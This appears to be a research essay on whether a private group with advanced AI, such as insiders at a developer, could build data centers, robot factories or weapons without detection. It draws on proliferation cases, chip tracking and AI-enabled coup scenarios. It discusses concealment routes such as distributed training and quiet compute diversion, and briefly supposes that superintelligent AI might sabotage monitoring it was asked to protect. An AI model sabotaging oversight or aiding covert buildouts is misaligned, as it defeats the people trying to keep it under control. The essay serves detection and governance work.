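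The table also leaves out facilities that officials found almost immediately. If an inspector shuts an illegal laboratory in its first week, the case may never make the news. Adding these cases would shorten the average delay for small private sites, perhaps by a lot. Nobody has counted these cases either, so the net effect of the two errors is unknown.

### What satellite images have changed

When Iraq began building Tarmiya, the sharpest satellite images an outsider could easily buy had 10-meter pixels. Baker notes that the IAEA began using satellite images only in the 1990s. The first commercial satellite with 1-meter images launched in 1999, and an outsider can now get sharper images every day.

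Commercial satellite imagery has probably shortened the time that a large excavation can go without public notice. Natanz went unnoticed for up to two years, Fordow for about three years, and the underground site at Behjatabad for about 11 months. Analysts found China's silo fields within 15 months. The cases are few, and the recent ones have the same selection problem. But an outsider in 1990 could not have made any of the recent discoveries from commercial images.

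Images have been less useful for identifying a building's purpose, as with the Syrian reactor and Behjatabad. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, point out that new thermal satellites can reveal the heat of reactors and enrichment plants. They would not have helped in Syria, because Israel bombed the reactor before it started running.

Allison and Herzog also explain why some work remains hard to detect. Enriching uranium usually takes a large plant or produces detectable emissions, but a country can assemble the weapon in a small laboratory or at several scattered sites. Monitoring has therefore concentrated on uranium and plutonium. Neither Aum's last batch of sarin nor the drones in Chelyabinsk required a large, distinctive plant at any stage of production.

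Detection has also tended to improve after failures. Inspectors gained wider powers because of what they had missed in Iraq, and Allison and Herzog attribute new ways of combining trade and shipping data to the exposure of Khan's network and Libya's program. An investigator today would have a better chance of connecting SCOPE's aluminum, its single large customer and the shipments to Dubai. Satellite images would add almost nothing, because the factory was a small engineering works and looked like one. They would not have helped in Reedley either, because one pixel of a daily image is more than 100 times as wide as a garden hose.

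## Whether a private group with better AI could build unnoticed

Aum Shinrikyo had about $1 billion and hundreds of technically trained members, yet its sarin plant never came close to its production target. A non-state group with much better AI than anyone else, such as insiders at an AI developer, might avoid those technical problems. It could use its AI to design machines and plan a project, and perhaps one day to run a factory with almost no employees.

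### How a small group could gain power

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that building a military force today takes many people a long time, so somebody would notice a private army and stop it while it was still weak. With advanced AI, however, a single AI company might do more military research in a few months than the rest of the world does in ten years. Once machines can also do the physical work, a factory could make weapons without employees who might report it.

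The paper describes several people who might try this. A head of state or senior officer could abuse procurement rules to build a personal guard. An executive at a company with a near monopoly on advanced AI could build a huge industrial base for commercial reasons, then convert it to military production when the government tried to break up the company. Davidson and colleagues think a chief executive could also attempt a secret military buildout, but they consider this riskier and less plausible, and they expect the more dangerous company to grow openly.

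The force might not need to be large. According to the paper, 60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981. These coups worked because the rest of the army did not intervene, so they provide little evidence of what it would take to defeat an army that fought back.

In Forethought's interview *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Damon Binder, a physicist by training, estimates how fast an economy could copy itself if labor were free. He uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. His main result is that output would double roughly once a year, even under heavy regulation, which would multiply it by 32 in five years.

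But this estimate is for a whole economy. A group that hid its factories from outside suppliers would have to make its own steel, motors and chips, and would almost certainly grow more slowly. Even at one doubling a year, a group that started with 1 megawatt of computing and relied on its own growth would need 3.3 years to reach 10 megawatts, roughly the size at which satellites can start to detect data centers, and 6.6 years to reach 100 megawatts. Buying from outside would be much faster, but suppliers would then know about the buildout.

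The argument also assumes robots that can do most manual work. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, most of which could do little useful work. Until that changes, AI can do much of the design and planning for a large factory, but the factory will still need hundreds or thousands of workers.

### How much capacity would matter

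Physical capacity is meaningful here if it lets a group do something a government or rival would have to take seriously. The four examples below differ greatly in size.

| Example | Power | Floor area | Permanent staff | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone workshop | Under 0.1 MW | 500 m² | 20 | Under $1 million |
| Computing cluster | 1 MW | 200 m² | A few | $30 million |
| Data center | 100 MW | 20,000 m² | About 50 | $3 billion |
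| Factory making 100,000 humanoid robots a year | About 10 MW | 100,000 m² | 400 to 8,000 | $0.5 to 1 billion |

The costs of the two computing sites come from Epoch AI's figure of $30 billion per gigawatt. All the workshop figures, and the power and cost of the robot factory, are rough guesses.

A megawatt of AI equipment takes up very little space. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* explains that a rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips draws more than 100 kilowatts and occupies about half a square meter of floor. Ten of these racks would draw more than a megawatt and fit in one room, with the cooling units outside.

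Such a cluster might do the intellectual work of a few people or of a large research institute. Davidson and colleagues cite estimates that a human brain performs between 10^13 and 10^17 operations a second. They also assume that an H100 performs 2 × 10^15 and is busy 40 percent of the time. If AI got as much out of each operation as a brain does, 1,000 H100-equivalents could run this many human-level workers:

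- low estimate: 1,000 × 8 × 10^14 / 10^17 = 8
- high estimate: 1,000 × 8 × 10^14 / 10^13 = 80,000

According to the paper, the high end is more plausible. A 100-megawatt data center could run 100 times as many AI workers. They could design a weapon or plan a purchase, but they could not build anything without a workshop.

The robot factory is modeled on RoboFab, a plant owned by the American company Agility Robotics. RoboFab covers 70,000 square feet and makes 150 to 500 humanoid robots a year, with a target of 10,000. Denain and Rivière assume that it will reach about 60 percent of that target, or 0.09 robots per square foot per year, which is close to the rate at car factories. At that density, making 100,000 robots a year would take about 1.1 million square feet.

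The number of workers is much less certain. Denain and Rivière's comparison with battery and car factories implies 400 to 1,200 people for a plant this size, while scaling up RoboFab's plan for 500 staff gives about 8,000.

### Finding computing sites of different sizes

*How to Catch a GPU* assesses how easily outsiders could detect computing sites of four sizes, assuming the owner does nothing to hide them.

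| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Electricity use | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Like an ordinary shop's or office's | Like that of millions of American businesses | Very low |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Like a hospital's | Like that of a hospital or cold store | Low |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Unusual for such a small building | Visible to the utility, but not unique | Fairly high |
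| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large | Obvious to the utility | High |

Small data centers are also far more common than large ones. The paper cites an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 worldwide above 0.1 megawatts, roughly 20 times the number above 10 megawatts. Larger sites can resemble cryptocurrency mines, which also have steady power demand. The US Energy Information Administration has found 137 such mines in the United States, with a combined capacity of more than 10 gigawatts.

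Other kinds of monitoring would not help much with the small sites. Most of a training run's traffic passes between machines inside the building, so someone intercepting the outside connection would see little of it. Vibration and sound sensors have to be close to a site, so they are useful for checking a suspected site but not for finding one.

The paper is weakest on deliberate concealment. Its authors say that they have not investigated it enough and that the uncertainty is large. They conclude that hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, but that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000. They also do not know what intelligence agencies can detect. The ratings in the table are therefore less reliable for a covert group than for owners who are not trying to hide.

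Some proposed treaties would apply to much smaller sites than a search can find. *How to Catch a GPU* lists the limits in four proposals. One would monitor clusters of 16 or more H100s, and two others would require a license at computing speeds equivalent to about 100 and 1,000 H100s. Satellite images could not enforce any of these three limits.

The computing needed to reach a given level of AI ability is also falling. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites estimates that better algorithms cut it about threefold each year, and that chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year. Together these would reduce the power needed by a factor of 4.8 a year, so training that took 100 megawatts would take 10 megawatts about 18 months later and 1 megawatt after three years. The threefold figure dates from 2024 and is probably too low now.

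Anyone with more computing can use the same algorithmic improvements to build better AI, so these improvements don't mean that a small cluster will soon be as good as a large one. The exception is a group with better AI that keeps its best algorithms to itself. Its 1-megawatt site might match a rival's 10-megawatt site, and an investigator who measured only the power would underestimate it.

### From data centers to factories

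The 10-megawatt threshold does not carry over to factories, because it depends on cooling equipment. A data center that draws 10 megawatts in 2,000 square meters uses 5 kilowatts per square meter and must shed all of it as heat. The robot factory in the earlier table uses about 0.1 kilowatts per square meter, a fiftieth as much. The factory is 50 times as large, so its construction would be easy to see, but the finished plant would look like a warehouse or any other assembly plant.

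A drone workshop has no large building or unusual equipment, so from outside it looks about as ordinary as the 100-chip container. Its workers and deliveries are the most likely things to reveal it. Denain and Rivière note that production of small military drones during the war in Ukraine began in "artisan workshops", without traditional factories, and rose to more than 2 million a year.

Supply records may be more useful for the robot factory. A humanoid robot needs about six planetary reducers and four cycloidal ones, which are precision gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. The world makes about 3 million of the first type a year and 2 million of the second. A factory making 100,000 robots a year would need:

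- planetary reducers: 100,000 × 6 / 3 million = 20 percent of world output
- cycloidal reducers: 100,000 × 4 / 2 million = 20 percent of world output

Any gear maker would notice a customer that size. But Denain and Rivière think a surge in demand could raise reducer production 10 to 30 times, and the same factory would then need only 1 or 2 percent of the supply. A group could also make its own gears, which do not require a clean room. Large reducer orders are therefore a good sign of a large robot factory for now, but reducers are much easier to make than AI chips.

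Factories also take less time to build than they used to. Tesla's plant in Shanghai went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Denain and Rivière put the fastest realistic time for a new robot factory in China at six to nine months, compared with two years or more in most Western countries. Converting an existing American car plant takes six to ten months.

### Looking for sites or following parts

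Epoch AI argues that nobody can hide the largest data centers. They produce so much heat in so little space that the cooling equipment has to stand outdoors, where it can release hot air or water vapor. Building them also takes thousands of people from several organizations, and it is hard to vet everyone. The Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had about 3,000 workers in July 2025. The whole project covers 875 acres and will cost about $32 billion. Epoch AI concludes that the common comparison between AI development and the secret Manhattan Project is somewhat misleading.

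This is convincing for a gigawatt site, but a group might not need one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that 20 data centers with 5,000 chips each could share a training run that would otherwise need 100,000 chips in one place. Each data center would draw about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes. The paper predicts that methods for this kind of distributed training will improve, and suggests that a state determined to break a treaty would accept a 30 percent increase in cost.

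It therefore recommends tracking AI chips instead of relying on a search for secret data centers, and gives two further reasons. A treaty would be about AI, but more than 80 percent of the electricity that data centers used in 2024 went to other work, so inspectors who visited every large site would waste most of their time. Also, fewer than 20 factories make the chips, while far more buildings could house them.

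The two positions are compatible because they apply to sites of different sizes. Satellite images are enough to find a gigawatt campus, and the proposal in the paper on treaties also includes monitoring construction. For a 6-megawatt site, the chip purchase is probably the best clue. Baker and colleagues add that data centers need many specialized parts besides chips, and that suppliers' statements and private documents could help reveal a hidden data center. They warn that inspectors would struggle to find a site that was underwater or otherwise hidden if its owner also kept good security.

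A private group is more exposed to this kind of tracking than a state. It can't make advanced chips, and it has no customs service to let a shipment through. It would have to get chips from the roughly one million that investigators may be unable to trace, or use chips it already owns legally, which is much easier for an AI developer.

### How a company differs from a state

A private company has fewer ways to hide a plant than a government, which can close the land around it, ban flights overhead and order the utility to keep quiet. The company has to buy its land from someone and connect to somebody else's grid, and officials who become suspicious can get a warrant and go inside.

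*How to Catch a GPU* lists two methods of detection that a hostile state could block. Aerial photography requires access to the airspace, and monitoring electricity use requires help from the utility. Neither requirement is a serious obstacle when the suspect is a company and its host government wants to know what it is building. Even a private association of pilots could photograph xAI's turbines from the air. A company is also less able than a state to punish people who talk, since it can sue a former employee for breaking a contract but cannot send one to prison.

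Companies have a large advantage in building unnoticed because people expect them to grow. A new data center or robot factory has an obvious commercial explanation, which may be true, whereas a new enrichment plant attracts foreign spies because it has few innocent explanations. The company can raise money publicly, hire whoever it likes and ask officials for a confidentiality agreement, as hundreds of ordinary companies do.

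Officials also have to be willing to act. Police raided Aum four months after the soil test, and Mississippi's regulator had approved xAI's turbines before they arrived. A group backed by a friendly government would have much of the protection a state has. This is one reason Davidson and colleagues worry as much about heads of state and senior officers as about company executives.

A private group with better AI would also be easier to single out, because only a small number of companies develop the most capable AI. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that intelligence agencies look for covert projects by first identifying the people and organizations most likely to run them. Watching these companies' leaders, purchases and affiliates is much less work than searching a million buildings. Watching them would not help if the group had stolen its AI or if nobody outside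 knew how far ahead it was.

### Growing in the open

A company that can build openly may not need to hide the construction, only what it intends to do with the capacity. Three comparisons suggest that, for large projects, hidden purpose is a bigger problem than hidden construction.

Past cases show that a building can be visible for years without revealing its purpose. Of the nine individual sites compared in the previous section, seven were above-ground buildings that anyone nearby could see, including the Syrian reactor and the centrifuge workshop in Malaysia. Their owners disguised what was inside or did not disclose it. The drone plant at Yelabuga also began in two halls that had been visible for months. The list includes only sites that somebody exposed.

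Warning time is also shorter when the building already exists. A Western government has two years or more to notice a new factory under construction, but it may have six to ten months if an owner converts an existing factory to a different product, and less if the two products are similar. A data center gives no physical warning, because its owner can switch the machines from serving customers to designing weapons within minutes.

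A large company could divert a meaningful amount of computing without anyone outside noticing. In late 2025, Epoch AI expected the most powerful data center of 2026 to have the computing power of 1.4 million H100 chips. One percent of that is 14,000 chips' worth, more than the smallest site that *How to Catch a GPU* considers mostly detectable. Diverting that much would require no new land, permits or equipment. A data center's workload normally varies by far more than 1 percent, so neither an electricity meter nor a thermal image would show the change.

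Epoch AI warns on its website that even a perfect analysis of a data center may not reveal who uses it or how much, 404 Media reported. That evidence is in the company's contracts and its records of which jobs ran on which machines, rather than in images. Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers share information about how they use their computing and protect their systems even against their own senior executives. They also want several independent parties to have access to the most capable AI, so that no small group has it alone.

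Open growth also carries risks for the group. Everyone knows where the factories are, so an alarmed government could seize them or cut off their power. A very large company also attracts competition regulators. Davidson and colleagues doubt that this would be enough, since antitrust cases often take years and a rich company can delay them further. A company that doubled in size every year would be eight times as large after a three-year lawsuit.

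The owner of a 1-megawatt cluster or a drone workshop gains little from a cover story because such small sites are already hard to find. Anyone who does come across one may still need a reason to investigate, such as the hose that Reedley's code enforcement officer saw.

### What AI changes for builders and watchers

Besides reducing the number of people who have to know about a project, AI could help a small team plan better by comparing more designs and suppliers than the team could study alone. This would probably have helped Aum, whose members made basic engineering mistakes. But better planning would not reduce the heat given off by a site that uses 100 megawatts of electricity.

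AI also helps those looking for a hidden buildout, because it greatly reduces the work of reading images and documents. The United States has about 3,100 counties, so a person who needed 20 minutes to check one council agenda from each would take more than 1,000 hours. A language model could do it overnight and repeat it every week. It could also compare each new company name with earlier deeds and permits, which would make code names less effective.

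However, the documents have to exist and be public. A model that read every agenda in Beaver Dam in the summer of 2024 would have found no mention of a data center. Similarly, AI can reduce the cost of studying images to almost nothing, but someone still has to take them and pay for them. At $15 per square kilometer, the low end of commercial prices, sharp images of all of Pennsylvania would cost about $1.8 million.

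Watchers can do this work with a public model that recognizes rows of chillers, even if the builder has a far better model. The builder's lead would matter more where the two sides compete directly, such as when the builder tries to break into the watchers' computers or forge records. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites a definition of today's most serious cyber operations as those involving about 1,000 people over several years and a budget of up to $1 billion. It suggests that human-level AI might allow such an operation to involve 100,000 AI workers.

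The same paper expresses doubt that anyone can now design a monitoring system that would withstand superintelligent AI. Such AI might evade the tracking of existing factories by finding a new way to make advanced chips. It might also sabotage a monitoring system that humans had asked it to protect. These possibilities are speculative, but they are a good reason not to rely on chip tracking forever.

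Investigators could also offer to work for a covert project, or pretend to run one. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* proposes sting operations to catch researchers willing to join illegal projects and chip owners willing to supply them. These tactics would work best against a group that still needed outsiders. A group whose AI did all the research would not need to recruit researchers, though it would still need chips.

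### Allison and Herzog's index

Allison and Herzog mathematically model the competition between evasion and detection. Their model is about states that seek nuclear weapons, but it shows how faster progress in AI might affect detection more generally. It gives each side a score, with detection starting at 50 and evasion at 20. Their index is evasion minus detection, so it starts at −30, and a negative number favors detection.

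Evasion improves smoothly, because companies keep developing better AI and manufacturing tools for commercial reasons. Detection improves in jumps, usually after a failure. It rises to 55 in year 3 and 59 in year 7. For a growth rate g and a time of t years:

- evasion = 120 / (1 + 5e^(−gt))
- chance of detection = 0.10 + 0.90 / (1 + e^(0.4 × index))

The model assumes that states begin secret weapons programs at a rate of 0.05 a year, or one every 20 years. The expected number of undetected programs is that rate times the chance of escaping detection, summed over ten years. Another scenario assumes a large early investment that raises detection to 62 in year 1, 72 in year 3 and 82 in year 6.

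| AI progress | Evasion first doubles in about | Evasion overtakes detection after | Undetected programs in ten years | With the large investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | 36 months | 6.3 years | 0.17 | 0.003 |
| Disruptive | 25 months | 4.4 years | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Transformative | 7 months | 1.1 years | 0.40 | 0.39 |

An expected 0.40 undetected programs means a 33 percent chance of at least one (1 − e^(−0.40)). If more states also tried because the odds were better, the expected number in the fastest scenario would rise to 1.44 and the chance to 76 percent.

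These figures illustrate an argument and are not measurements. The scores have no unit, and Allison and Herzog chose the starting values to reflect a general view that detection is ahead. They state that the index is not a tool for prediction.

The results follow closely from the assumptions. In the fastest scenario, evasion overtakes detection after about a year, and the chance of detection then drops almost to its minimum of 10 percent. The expected number of undetected buildouts is roughly 0.05 attempts per year × a 0.9 chance of escaping detection × 9 years, or 0.40. Doubling the assumed rate of attempts would double this number. The large investment barely helps in this scenario because detection stops at 82, while evasion can rise to 120.

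The starting index of −30 is also hard to reconcile with history. It implies that watchers would detect more than 99.99 percent of secret programs, yet Iraq, Syria and Iran each kept a nuclear site hidden for years. By the article's own formula, raising the minimum chance of detection from 10 to 15 percent would reduce the risk in the fastest scenarios by only about 6 percent, but the article says it would halve the risk.

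In Allison and Herzog's model, if evasion improves steadily while detection improves only after a scandal, the people monitoring can fall behind even though each of their upgrades works. When evasion is growing fast, making an improvement two years earlier reduces the risk more than making it twice as large.

To replace the invented scores for private groups, researchers would have to measure how often searchers find sites of a given size. One team could compile a secret list of real data centers and factories from 1 to 100 megawatts, and another could try to find them using public images and records. Repeating the test every year with the latest AI would show whether the smallest site that searchers can reliably find is getting larger or smaller.
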